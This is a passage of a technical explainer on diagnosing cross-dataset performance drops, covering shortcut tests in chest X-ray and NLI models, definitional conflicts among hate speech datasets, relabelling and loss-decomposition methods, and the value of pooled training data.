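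DeGrave and colleagues then tested other explanations for the gap. Simpler models had the same gap, so the network's complexity did not cause it. The gap also remained when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so that difference in labels is an unlikely cause. The high in-dataset score on the Spanish data does not rule out a harder target, because shortcuts could have inflated that score too.

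In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) trained a network to distinguish German COVID-19 patients from NIH patients with other kinds of pneumonia. Its AUC was 1.00 on held-out images from these sources and 0.38 on images from new ones. The second score is worse than guessing, which suggests that the network had learned a feature associated with the opposite class in the new data. When both classes came from the Valencia region, the AUC fell less, from 0.96 to 0.63.

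Ben Ahmed and colleagues had already cropped the images to the lungs, so removing the corners and borders was not enough to prevent the drop. Cropping leaves differences in exposure and image processing within the lungs.

In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) drew both classes from the same hospitals, training ten published models on 20,515 X-rays from 25 UK hospital centres. The in-dataset AUCs ranged from 0.63 to 0.75, far below the earlier near-perfect results. At a UK hospital trust that had contributed no training data, they ranged from 0.65 to 0.78. The average was 0.71 in both cases.

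One would expect this if shortcuts had produced the earlier scores, but the studies differ in too many ways for a controlled comparison. The UK data could also contain shortcuts, because Harkness and colleagues automatically counted X-rays from before 2019 as negative, and older images may look different. On X-rays from a hospital in Granada, the average AUC fell to 0.65. The Spanish dataset matched X-rays with positive tests within a much narrower time window, so it's unclear how much of that fall came from the images.

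### Leaving out part of the input

When an input has several parts, researchers can train a model on only one part that should not be enough to solve the task. If the model clearly does better than always guessing the same label, that part contains clues to the label.

One example is natural language inference, where the first sentence of each pair is called the premise and the second the hypothesis. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, where always giving the most common label scores 34.3%. On MultiNLI's two test sets, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, where always giving the most common label scores about 35%.

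The clues came from how people wrote the hypotheses. For SNLI, paid workers read an image caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. To write a false sentence quickly, they often used "nobody" or "no", or described someone as sleeping. For true sentences, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". Sentences that might be true tended to be longer because the workers added a detail or a purpose.

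Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same test on ten datasets, using a neural network. It beat the most common label on six of them. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote them for a given label | 69.0 | 34.3 |
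| MultiNLI | Workers wrote them for a given label | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SPR | Templates applied to an older dataset | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| JOCI | Automatic generation, labelled by people | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| SICK | Rules applied to existing sentences, labelled by people | 56.9 | 56.9 |

On SPR, the hypothesis-only model beat 80.6%, the best published result for models that read both sentences. Its largest relative improvements over always guessing the same label were on SNLI (about 101%) and MultiNLI (about 57%), where workers knew the label before they wrote the hypothesis.

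Replacing the workers with language models made the clues stronger. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) had three language models write new hypotheses from the SNLI instructions. A hypothesis-only version of BERT scored between 86% and 96% on these hypotheses, compared with 72% on the human-written ones. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in its hypotheses.

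These scores establish only the first condition for a harmful shortcut. To check the second, researchers can test the partial-input model on another dataset. Proebsting and Poliak trained a version of BERT on human-written hypotheses, and it scored 72% on its own dataset but 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4. A model that relied on clues in the hypotheses would therefore appear to generalise.

Clues learned from one dataset don't always help on another. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, trained hypothesis-only models and measured their AUC on other datasets. The model trained on MultiNLI scored 0.73 on MultiNLI, 0.65 on SNLI, 0.61 on SICK and 0.46 on JOCI. Since chance is 0.5, the clues in MultiNLI are still useful on SNLI but slightly misleading on JOCI.

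A low partial-input score doesn't show that a dataset is free of shortcuts either. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) added a code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, so that only the two words together revealed the label. A model given just the premise or just the hypothesis could learn nothing from the added words, but a model given both could solve every example without understanding either sentence. They found a milder version in SNLI itself, where adding only the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised BERT's accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%, even though that noun usually tells a person nothing useful.

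Researchers now use the same test for questions about images. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) trained a language model on part of a benchmark's questions and answers, without the images, and tested it on the rest. Training raised the model's accuracy by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 on CV-Bench, two benchmarks with template-based questions. An untrained model would have missed the patterns in the questions and answers that made these gains possible.

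Repeating the test helps to distinguish correct answers based on clues from lucky guesses. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports a run of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 522 visual tasks with the images and videos removed. The model passed 67 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only four all three times. The difference was mostly because a guess can pass a question with two possible answers.

A model that can reason may succeed on partial input without relying on a shortcut. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models the answer choices of multiple-choice questions without the questions. GPT-5 chose correctly 55.7% of the time on ARC, a school science test. The models' written reasoning often included a guess at the missing question. When it did on ARC, the guess matched the real question's meaning in 83%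 of correct answers but only 9% of wrong ones. Working out a question from its possible answers takes some knowledge of science, although the models may also have seen the questions in training.

### Editing one feature at a time

A partial-input test shows that a model could succeed without the rest of the input, but not that a model trained on the whole input ignores the rest. A counterfactual edit tests directly whether it does, by changing one part of an example and comparing the model's answers before and after.

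In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) collected examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had answered correctly. They then rewrote the premise to change the correct label, without changing the hypothesis. In one SNLI example, a girl walking an ox through a green field became a girl riding an ox across the Sahara. This changed the correct label for the hypothesis, that she is riding her ox in a desert, from contradiction to entailment.

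A model that relied only on the hypothesis would give the same answer as before and get the edited example wrong. The language model RoBERTa, trained on both sentences, got about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI examples right, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set. It clearly used the premise, but perhaps not as much as it should have. It did worst when the label changed from neutral to entailment, getting 42% right.

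This result also affects how to interpret an experiment by Gururangan and colleagues. They divided the SNLI test set into easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier answered correctly, and hard examples, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on clues in the hypothesis. But a model that used only the same clues as the classifier would have failed on every hard example, so the 72.7% score is also evidence that the model used the premise.

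Editing images can also test for shortcuts, but the test needs a control because pasting anything into an X-ray might change the model's output. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left and right markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. They then swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four had as large an effect on the negative image, and none did on the positive one. This is strong evidence that the model responded to the markers in these two images, though one pair can't show how often markers determined its predictions.

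An edit can also repair a test question. Balepur and colleagues describe a question about which object best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat. The choices were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Shown only the choices, a model correctly chose the engine because it was the only object that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer chose the correct answer.

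If researchers change only the suspected feature and the model's answers stay the same, they can rule out reliance on that feature for those examples. The model may still rely on other features they didn't edit.

### Rebalancing the data

Balanced resampling removes the link between a feature and the label from the training data. If the drop in score between benchmarks shrinks after retraining on the resampled data, the link probably contributed to it. If the drop remains even though the model has stopped using the feature, something else is causing it.

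The simplest method is to draw the same mix of labels for each value of the feature, as Zech and colleagues did for the two hospitals. This is harder when the feature is a whole sentence. Zhang and colleagues instead gave each training example the weight

w = 1 / P(y|h),

where P(y|h) is the probability of its label given only the hypothesis, as estimated by a version of BERT. For example, Proebsting and Poliak found that 93% of the SNLI hypotheses containing "Nobody" were contradictions. Judged by that word alone, each of these contradictions would get a weight of about 1.1. If the other two labels had 3.5% each, their examples would get a weight of about 29. All three labels would then have the same total weight, and "Nobody" would no longer predict any of them.

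Such large weights make training unstable when the estimated probabilities are slightly wrong, so Zhang and colleagues used

w = 1 / [(1 − ε)P(y|h) + ε].

A higher ε keeps the weights closer together but leaves more of the clue in place. With ε = 0.1, the weight of 29 falls to about 8. These are the results for a neural network trained on MultiNLI, before and after weighting with ε = 0.1:

| Target | AUC of the original hypothesis-only model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change |
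|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.73 | 76.2% | 71.5% | −4.7 |
| SNLI | 0.65 | 68.5% | 64.2% | −4.3 |
| SICK | 0.61 | 56.7% | 58.4% | +1.6 |
| JOCI | 0.46 | 41.2% | 48.8% | +7.6 |

The model lost more accuracy on datasets where the clues were more useful, and it gained the most on JOCI, where the clues were misleading. Accuracy on JOCI rose at all five values of ε that the researchers tried. This pattern fits the shortcut explanation much better than a single smaller drop would. The improvement on SICK is weak evidence, since always answering "neutral" scores nearly as well.

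The weighting also has a drawback unrelated to shortcuts. Giving a few examples very large weights is like training on a smaller dataset, which may explain part of the drop in performance on MultiNLI and SNLI. A useful control is to weaken the training data at random by a similar amount. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* used this kind of control when removing guessable questions from test sets. On VSI-Bench, removing these questions widened the gap between models with and without images more than removing the same share at random did. On MMMU, it did no better than random removal.

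Deleting the examples with obvious clues is riskier than balancing them. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if someone removes every contradiction containing "no", the remaining examples with that word will have other labels, so the word becomes a clue to those labels instead.

### Estimating how much of the drop a shortcut explains

Finding a shortcut in a model doesn't prove that it caused the drop in score. The model may rely on the feature only slightly, or the feature may predict the label almost as well in the target dataset. Several features can also carry overlapping information, so the model can still use the others when one is removed. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) found that removing the identified shortcut features from a classifier of malicious prompts barely changed its score.

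A model with a good cross-dataset score may still rely on shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam even in images from new hospitals. If either is linked to COVID-19 in both the original and new datasets, it can raise the model's scores on both.

A rough calculation can show whether a shortcut is large enough to explain a drop. Divide the source test set into examples where the feature points to the correct label and examples where it points to the wrong one, and measure the model's accuracy on each. If these accuracies stayed the same in the target, its score would be

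q × A₁ + (1 − q) × A₂,

where q is the share of target examples in which the feature points to the correct label, and A₁ and A₂ are the accuracies on the two groups.

Suppose a boat detector is right 95% of the time when the background fits the label (boats on water, other things on land) and 60% of the time when it doesn't. If the background fits in 90% of the source pictures, the in-dataset score is 91.5%. If it fits in only half of the target pictures, the expected score there is 77.5%, a drop of 14 points.

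If the detector actually scores 65% on the target, the changed link between boats and water accounts for roughly 14 of the 26.5 points. The estimate is rough because the pictures with unusual backgrounds may be harder for other reasons; for example, some boats may be half hidden under a cover. The remaining 12.5 points have some other cause, such as unfamiliar kinds of boat or a different rule for what counts as a boat.

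## Checking whether the labels mean the same thing

A model trained on dataset A can lose points on dataset B for applying A's definition correctly. Suppose A's builders reserve "hate speech" for attacks on people as members of a group, while B's builders count any vicious insult. If a tweet viciously insults one person but doesn't mention any group, a model that has learned A's definition perfectly will label it "not hateful", which counts as an error on B.

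This conflict is a concept shift, and removing it requires new labels or a better way to convert one dataset's labels into the other's. Changing the inputs cannot remove it. Even if developers corrected the spelling in B's tweets, gave both datasets the same format, or trained on the tweets in A that look most like B's, the model would still give the insult A's label, because none of these steps adds information about B's rule.

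### Four definitions of hate speech

Hate speech is a clear example because teams that build datasets tend to write their own definitions of it. *Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) lists five points on which definitions can differ: which groups count as targets, whether these include socially dominant groups, whether it matters who is speaking, how the text refers to the group, and what harm the text might lead to. In the paper's example, "They should lock you up!" is threatening but isn't hate speech until a slur for a particular group is added at the end.

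Four widely used collections of tweets, each named after its first author, show how much this matters. Waseem is the set from earlier sections with tweets labelled sexist, racist or neither, and Basile is the SemEval 2019 set. The table takes the labels and annotators from Yin and Zubiaga, and the analysis of definitions from *Hate Speech Criteria* and *DEFVERIFY* (Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens, 2024).

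| Dataset | Labels for harmful tweets | Targets in the definition | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem | Racism, sexism | Minorities by race or gender, not dominant groups | Experts |
| Davidson | Hate speech, offensive | None named | Crowd workers |
| Founta | Hate speech, abusive | Named, with no rule on dominant groups | Crowd workers |
| Basile | Hateful | Women and immigrants | Crowd workers |

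A tweet attacking disabled people falls outside both Waseem's and Basile's definitions, but Davidson's annotators could label it hate speech. Waseem's definition covers slurs and stereotypes, while Davidson's and Founta's mention neither.

Davidson and Founta each have a category between hate speech and harmless text, so researchers who convert the labels to yes or no must also decide where to put it. In Davidson, 5.8% of the tweets are hate speech and 77.4% are offensive, so the positive share is 83.2% if offensive tweets count as hateful and 5.8% if they don't. Recent studies have made opposite choices. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) counts offensive texts as hateful in three datasets, and warns that such merging may inflate recall on datasets with a broader positive class. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*,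 count everything except hate speech as not hateful. Two teams could therefore give the same tweet opposite labels, even though they started from the same annotations.

### How much of the drop comes from definitions

Models transfer poorly between these datasets. According to Yin and Zubiaga's review, Gröndahl and colleagues found that two neural networks lost more than 30 points of F1, averaged over the classes, when trained on one Twitter hate speech dataset and tested on another. Arango and colleagues found drops of similar size from Waseem to Basile, as discussed earlier. Swamy and colleagues trained BERT on Waseem, Davidson, Founta and a fourth set of offensive tweets, and found drops of 2 to 30 points.

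These drops can't show how much the definitions matter, because the topics, search terms, authors and label proportions also changed. Fortuna and colleagues tried to compare the labels directly by averaging numerical representations of the words in each class. Davidson's "hate speech" was far from Waseem's "racism" and "sexism" but fairly close to Basile's "hate speech", which fits the poor transfer between Davidson and Waseem. However, the averages describe only the tweets' vocabulary, so two datasets whose annotators applied identical rules to different topics would also look far apart.

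There is also evidence that models can transfer between datasets whose labels differ. Yin and Zubiaga describe an experiment by Caselli and colleagues, who labelled tweets for abuse, a broader category than hate speech. BERT trained on these tweets did better on Basile's test set than BERT trained on Basile's training set. Caselli and colleagues credit the quality of their annotation and the larger size of their dataset.

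Models can also transfer badly when the definitions are similar. Bokaei and colleagues trained a model on each of 14 languages and tested each model on all 14, using datasets with broadly consistent definitions of hate speech. F1 was between 75 and 96 when the training and test languages matched. It varied widely when they differed. A model trained on Urdu scored 85 on Hindi, while one trained on Chinese scored 38 on Arabic. Linguistic similarity was the strongest predictor of transfer among the factors they measured. Because the language changed in every transfer test, we can't tell from these results how much the remaining differences in definition contributed.

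### Testing models against written definitions

A dataset's written definition may not match the rule that a model learns from its labels. In *DEFVERIFY*, Khurana and colleagues checked six datasets, including Waseem, Davidson and Founta, for this mismatch. They broke each definition into elements, such as the groups it protects and whether it covers slurs or calls for violence. They then took HateCheck, a set of 2,968 short and deliberately straightforward test sentences, and tagged each sentence with the elements it contains. Finally, they trained models on each dataset and measured their accuracy on each element.

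Because the sentences are simple, Khurana and colleagues expected an accuracy of at least 80% on anything a definition covers. Models trained on most of the datasets fell short. Those trained on Waseem did badly on race and gender, the two subjects the dataset is about, likely because it has too few relevant examples. Only 64 tweets in the training data contain the word "black", and annotators labelled just 11 of those racist.

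Khurana and colleagues also found that models did not tend to transfer better between datasets with similar definitions. This evidence is limited because they measured only the share of hateful texts that each model caught, not how many harmless ones it flagged. The best model caught 90% of the hate speech in Davidson and 95% in HateXplain, another of the six datasets. More than half of its training texts were hateful, so it may simply have flagged many texts. Still, anyone who compares two sets of guidelines should also compare how annotators labelled examples.

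*xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) splits the judgement of whether a text is hate speech into ten yes/no questions, such as whether it targets a protected group, contains a slur, calls for exclusion, or only quotes someone else's hatred. A language model answers the questions, and a decision tree trained on one dataset's labels turns the answers into a verdict. The questions are the same for every dataset, so only the small tree has to learn how each dataset weighs the answers.

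The checklist had a higher AUC than asking the language model directly in 37 of 40 comparisons, covering eight models and five datasets. Part of this gain may come from the labelled examples used to train the tree, since asking directly used none. Compared with fine-tuning, the checklist had the higher average AUC on other datasets in only 8 of 24 cases, covering eight models and three source datasets.

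Girón and colleagues emphasise that the checklist keeps more of its in-dataset AUC than fine-tuning does, but this measure has the same weakness as percent drop. With the smallest model and the largest source dataset, the checklist kept 108% of its in-dataset AUC on average and fine-tuning kept 99%, but the checklist's average AUC on the other datasets was 0.68, compared with 0.85 for fine-tuning.

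The checklist may be more useful for diagnosis. If texts with the same ten answers are usually labelled hateful in dataset A and harmless in dataset B, researchers know which texts to read first. They still need to read them, because two very different tweets can produce the same answers.

### Two notions of contradiction

In natural language inference, the definition of a contradiction can differ between datasets. One SNLI premise describes a man with a tattoo on his arm, with vehicles and buildings behind him. The hypothesis is "A man with no tattoos is getting a massage", and SNLI labels the pair a contradiction. The label makes sense if both sentences have to describe the same scene. In strict logic, the sentences don't conflict, because they could be about two different men.

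Talman and Chatzikyriakidis suggest that SICK uses a narrower notion of contradiction than SNLI, closer to logical contradiction. For example, SICK labels a pair as a contradiction when one sentence says that a man in a black helmet is pushing a bicycle and the other says that no man is doing so. In a pair that SICK labels neutral, one sentence describes a young child running over fallen leaves and the other describes a young child lying on a gravel road covered with dead leaves. BERT trained on SNLI predicted contradiction for this second pair, which would be correct under SNLI's convention.

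SICK isn't strictly logical either. It labels a blond child and a dark-haired child going down a slide a contradiction, even though there could be two children. The narrower notion also doesn't explain all the errors behind BERT's fall on SICK to the level of always guessing the same label. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis print five randomly chosen errors that BERT made after training on SNLI, and the narrower notion doesn't account for three of them. In one of those three, nobody is typing in one sentence and someone is typing in the other. BERT called the pair neutral, which is wrong under both definitions. Five errors are too few to estimate how much of the drop comes from the labels, but relabelling a larger sample could answer that.

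### Labels or images in chest X-rays

Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, argue that chest X-ray models transfer poorly because of a shift in the labels, not in the images. They trained networks on four large public datasets totalling more than 200,000 X-rays and tested them across datasets on up to 18 findings.

How well the models transferred depended heavily on the finding. They recognised an enlarged heart, or fluid in or around the lungs, fairly well in other datasets. They did worst on "infiltration", a loose term for a shadow in the lung. For pneumonia, models trained elsewhere did poorly on the NIH dataset but well on others. Cohen and colleagues reason that if only the images differed between datasets, it would be surprising for more than half the findings to transfer well while the rest varied so much.

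This argument has a gap, because a change in the images can affect some findings more than others. A different exposure, or the researchers' reduction of the images to 224 × 224 pixels, should obscure a small, faint shadow more than the outline of an enlarged heart. Shortcuts can also affect one finding but not another, as in the study by Zech and colleagues, where pneumonia was linked to the hospital.

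The most direct evidence comes from NIH X-rays that other teams relabelled, because both sets of labels describe the same images. The new positive labels generally agreed poorly with the NIH ones, with an F1 of only 10% for pneumonia. Two of the relabellings, one by Google and one for a Kaggle competition, agreed better with each other on lung opacity, with an F1 of 73%.

Two sets of labels can agree on almost every image and still have an F1 of only 10%. Suppose two teams label 10,000 X-rays, each finds 120 cases of pneumonia, and only 12 of these are the same. They agree on 97.8% of the X-rays, but their F1 is 10%. A model that exactly reproduced one team's labels would miss 108 of the other team's 120 cases.

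The relabelled images therefore show that the labels conflict, but not why. The NIH labels may contain mistakes. The doctor who wrote the original report may also have known the patient's history, which isn't in the image. In that case P(y|x) can differ even though everyone agrees on what pneumonia is. Cohen and colleagues doubt that automatic labelling software caused the conflict, because two programs gave very similar labels to the same reports. But two programs can make the same mistakes, and when a radiologist checked some of the reports, agreement was as low as 0.46 F1 for one finding.

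Cohen and colleagues also found that models trained on different datasets could both have a good AUC but disagree about individual patients. The models had learned from different images as well as different labels, so either or both could have caused the disagreement.

A later study suggests that neither cause dominates everywhere. In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) studied models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans, using data from 53 patients, four hospital centres and seven annotators. They reweighted the scans to estimate how the score would change if only the images or only the annotation style differed. The score was the overlap between the model's outline and the annotator's.

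When they trained on one annotator and tested on another, annotation style accounted for 7.4% on average and the images for 1.6%. When they tested on a new centre, the images accounted for 6.5% and annotation style for 2.6%. The spread around each average is larger than the average itself, so these figures may not hold for any single pair of datasets. The general pattern is still plausible, and it is evidence against blaming the labels for every failure in medical imaging.

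### Relabelling a sample of the target dataset

The most direct test is to relabel some of B under A's rules:

1. Give A's guidelines and some of its labelled examples to at least two annotators.
2. Draw a random sample from B's test set and mix in some unused examples from A. Ask the annotators to label everything under A's rules, without showing them the existing labels or the model's predictions.
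3. Measure how often the annotators agree with each other, with A's labels and with B's labels, then settle their disagreements by discussion.
4. Calculate the score that the new labels would get on B if they were a model's predictions. This is the ceiling for a model that applies A's rules perfectly.
5. Rescore the model's existing predictions against the new labels.

The examples from A are a control, needed because a dataset's labels may not follow its written definition closely, as Khurana and colleagues found. If the annotators can't reproduce A's labels on A's own examples, their labels for B don't represent A's rule either. The sample from B has to be random because a sample of only the model's errors would miss answers that change from right to wrong when B is relabelled.

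Raw agreement can be high by chance, so it helps to report Cohen's kappa as well,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the two sets of labels were unrelated. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

The following example uses invented numbers. A hate speech model scores 88% accuracy on A and 66% on B, a drop of 22 points. Annotators relabel 500 of B's tweets under A's rules:

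| | Hateful under A's rules | Not hateful under A's rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful in B | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Not hateful in B | 10 | 290 | 300 |
| Total | 130 | 370 | 500 |

The two sets of labels agree on 410 tweets, so the ceiling on accuracy is 82%, with a 95% margin of error of about 3 points. Agreement expected by chance is 0.26 × 0.40 + 0.74 × 0.60 = 0.548, which gives a kappa of 0.60. For F1 on the hateful class, the ceiling is 2 × 120 / (130 + 200), or 0.73. Of the 90 disagreements, 80 are tweets labelled hateful only in B. Reading them might show, for instance, that B's hateful class includes insults to individuals.

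Suppose the model gets 330 of the 500 tweets right under B's labels and 390 right under the new ones. Its accuracy rises from 66% to 78%, and the drop from A shrinks from 22 points to 10. The conflicting definitions therefore account for about 12 points. The other 10 need another explanation, such as unfamiliar slang or a shortcut.

The 12 points are fewer than the 18 points of conflict because the model doesn't always follow A's rule. On each of the 90 disputed tweets, a yes/no answer must match exactly one of the two labels. The model's answer matched A's rule on 75 and B's label on 15, a net difference of 60 tweets, or 12% of the sample. If the matches had split evenly, rescoring would not have changed the score, and the conflict in definitions would not explain the drop.

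Some of the conflict may be ordinary inconsistency. If the annotators match A's own labels on only 95% of the control examples, up to about 5 of the 18 points could occur even if the definitions were the same. The same annotators can also label the sample under B's guidelines, to separate the effect of the written rules from the habits of the people applying them.

The ceiling applies only to a model that follows A's rules, since one that misapplies them may agree with B more often by luck. Rescoring also doesn't make the model better for someone who needs B's definition, so 66% is still the relevant score for that person.

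### Splitting a drop into inputs and labels

Relabelling requires people who can apply A's rules, but many dataset builders don't publish their labelling guidelines. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a method that uses only the existing labels. It compares the model's errors on the two datasets for the kinds of input that both contain.

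Let R_A(x) be the model's average loss on input x when the labels come from A, and R_B(x) the same with labels from B. Let S be a distribution of inputs that are common in both datasets. The increase in loss then splits into three terms:

loss on B − loss on A = (E_S[R_A] − E_A[R_A]) + E_S[R_B − R_A] + (E_B[R_B] − E_S[R_B]).

The middle term keeps the inputs fixed and changes only how the labels depend on them. The other two terms measure changes in the inputs. The left term is large when the shared inputs are harder than A's usual ones, and the right term is large when B has many hard inputs that are rare or missing in A.

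Cai and colleagues have no examples drawn from S, so they reweight the examples from A and B. They train a classifier to tell the datasets apart, as in the dataset signature test. With equal numbers of examples from A and B, let π(x) be the classifier's estimate of the probability that x came from B. Each example from A gets the weight π(x), and each example from B gets 1 − π(x). An input from A with π = 0.5 therefore counts 25 times as much as one with π = 0.02, which is unlikely to have come from B. The weighted average losses on A and B estimate E_S[R_A] and E_S[R_B], and subtraction gives the three terms.

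Cai and colleagues tried this on models that predict from census data whether someone has a job. They created the shifts themselves, so they knew what the method should find. The terms are in percentage points of error:

| Source → target | Harder shared inputs | Changed labels given inputs | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia → Maryland, without education data | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
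| People aged up to 25 → general population | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |

In the second case, the method correctly attributes nearly the whole drop to older people, who were missing from the model's training data. The main danger in reading the results is that a missing variable can look like a difference in what the labels mean, as in the first case. There, the label term is by far the largest, even though having a job means the same thing in both states. People in Maryland tend to be better educated, education affects employment, and the researchers had left education out of the data. Two people with identical records therefore had different chances of having a job depending on their state. When the researchers added education and retrained the model on West Virginia, its accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70%.

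A large label term means that similar inputs have different labels in the two datasets. This may be because the datasets define the label differently or because information is missing. In hate speech detection, the missing information could be the earlier messages in a conversation, if one team's annotators saw them and the other's didn't. Relabelling under A's rules, with the same context that A's annotators had, can help distinguish these explanations.

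The method also needs labelled examples from both datasets and a score that averages a loss over examples, such as accuracy but not F1. Above all, it needs inputs that the datasets share. In the pneumonia study, a network could tell NIH X-rays from Mount Sinai ones almost without error. With so little overlap, a handful of unusual X-rays would get most of the weight, and we could learn little about the rest from the label term.

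Researchers can create more overlap by replacing the raw inputs with a simpler description, but the result then depends on which description they choose. Cai and colleagues used a network's internal features as the inputs when they broke down a satellite image classifier's drop in performance between older and newer images. The label term was −0.04 points for a network with ordinary training and 5.29 points for one trained to make the features of old and new images hard to tell apart. The images and labels were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the features.

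A single dataset is a useful check on such methods because one set of guidelines covers all its examples. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) applies a related test to CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not. A classifier was 1.3% less accurate on comments that mention women than on the others. The test gave evidence that changed inputs had lowered accuracy for some group of comments, but no evidence that changed labels had.

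Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, proposes a test that needs no task model at all. One classifier guesses which dataset an example came from using only the input, and another uses the input and its label. If the label helps, the datasets label similar inputs differently. The measure is the difference between the two classifiers' average log losses on held-out examples,

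D = CE(Z|X) − CE(Z|X,Y),

where Z is the dataset. If the inputs have the same distribution and each input has one fixed label in each dataset, D divided by ln 2 is the share of inputs on which the labels conflict. A conflict on 15% of inputs would give a D of about 0.10.

In one experiment, Oda swapped two easily confused classes in a region containing 22% of the data. Tests of the inputs alone found nothing, while D detected the change clearly. But D can't exceed ln 2 minus the information the inputs alone give about the dataset, so a value near zero is inconclusive when the two datasets' inputs are easy to tell apart. The method has not yet been shown to work on real disagreements. On a set of small photographs labelled by many people, it detected random errors that Oda had added to 10% of the labels, but found no measurable difference between fast and slow annotators or between more and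 less accurate ones.

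## Training for better transfer between datasets

Training on more data may do little to raise a low cross-dataset score if the added examples come from a dataset that poorly matches the test data. Torralba and Efros estimated how many examples from one dataset it takes to replace one example from another.

### What an example from another dataset is worth

They trained car detectors on growing numbers of examples and plotted average precision (AP) on PASCAL VOC against the size of the training set. A detector trained on LabelMe needed more examples to reach a given score than one trained on PASCAL. The sample value α expresses the difference as a ratio:

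AP(PASCAL → PASCAL, n) = AP(LabelMe → PASCAL, n/α),

where n is the number of training examples. The estimate for α was 0.26, so 1,000 PASCAL examples do as much for the PASCAL score as about 3,850 from LabelMe.

To find α, Torralba and Efros plotted the logarithm of the error, 1 − AP, against the logarithm of n, and the points fell on straight lines. Dividing n by α moves a curve sideways by a fixed distance on a logarithmic axis, so they could slide one curve until it matched the other and calculate α from the shift. This gives a single value of α only if the lines are parallel. If the LabelMe curve levelled off at larger values of n, adding more LabelMe examples might never be enough, but they saw no sign of this.

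PASCAL had 1,250 car examples. Torralba and Efros assumed that a gain of perhaps 10 points would take ten times as much data. Because they counted each LabelMe example as equivalent to 0.26 PASCAL examples, reaching that total with LabelMe data would take 1,250 × 10 / 0.26, or roughly 50,000 examples.

The value of a training example depends on the direction of transfer. A PASCAL example was worth 0.50 of a LabelMe example for a model tested on LabelMe, and a Caltech-101 example was worth nothing for one tested on PASCAL. Across the 20 pairs of different datasets, the highest value was 0.91, for SUN09 examples on LabelMe.

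### When pooling helps and when it hurts

Adding training examples from other datasets can also hurt performance. In *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*, Khosla, Zhou and colleagues trained a linear classifier on four datasets combined to find images of cars. Its average precision, averaged over the four test sets, was 0.699. Classifiers trained only on the dataset matching each test set averaged 0.743, even though the combined training data included all of their examples.

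Their remedy was to give each dataset i its own weights,

wᵢ = w + Δᵢ,

where w is common to all datasets and Δᵢ holds what is peculiar to one. Training keeps Δᵢ small and asks both w and wᵢ to classify dataset i's examples correctly. With its own Δᵢ, each dataset's score returned to about the level of separate training (0.742 on average). For a new dataset, only w is available. Across five kinds of object, w scored 2.8 points higher on unseen datasets than ordinary pooling did.

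In *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023) combined 13 hate speech datasets and found that neural language models handle mixed data better. They kept only English tweets, removed near-duplicates and converted all labels to hateful or not hateful. Offensive tweets counted as hateful only if they targeted a group. This left 83,230 tweets, a third of them hateful.

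They trained five models in three ways: on the full pool of 58,213 training tweets, on the best single dataset, and on a small mix the same size as that dataset (1,146 to 5,290 tweets). The small mix drew on all the datasets, and half of its tweets were hateful. They then tested the models on twelve of the pooled datasets and on 171 new tweets. The scores are F1 averaged over the two classes. The averages for the support vector machine (SVM), the only model that isn't a neural network, are recalculated here because the published ones don't match its individual scores.

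| Model | Twelve datasets: single source | Twelve datasets: small mix | Twelve datasets: full pool | New tweets: single source | New tweets: small mix | New tweets: full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet | 58.3 | 68.6 | 70.1 | 58.6 | 69.2 | 61.0 |
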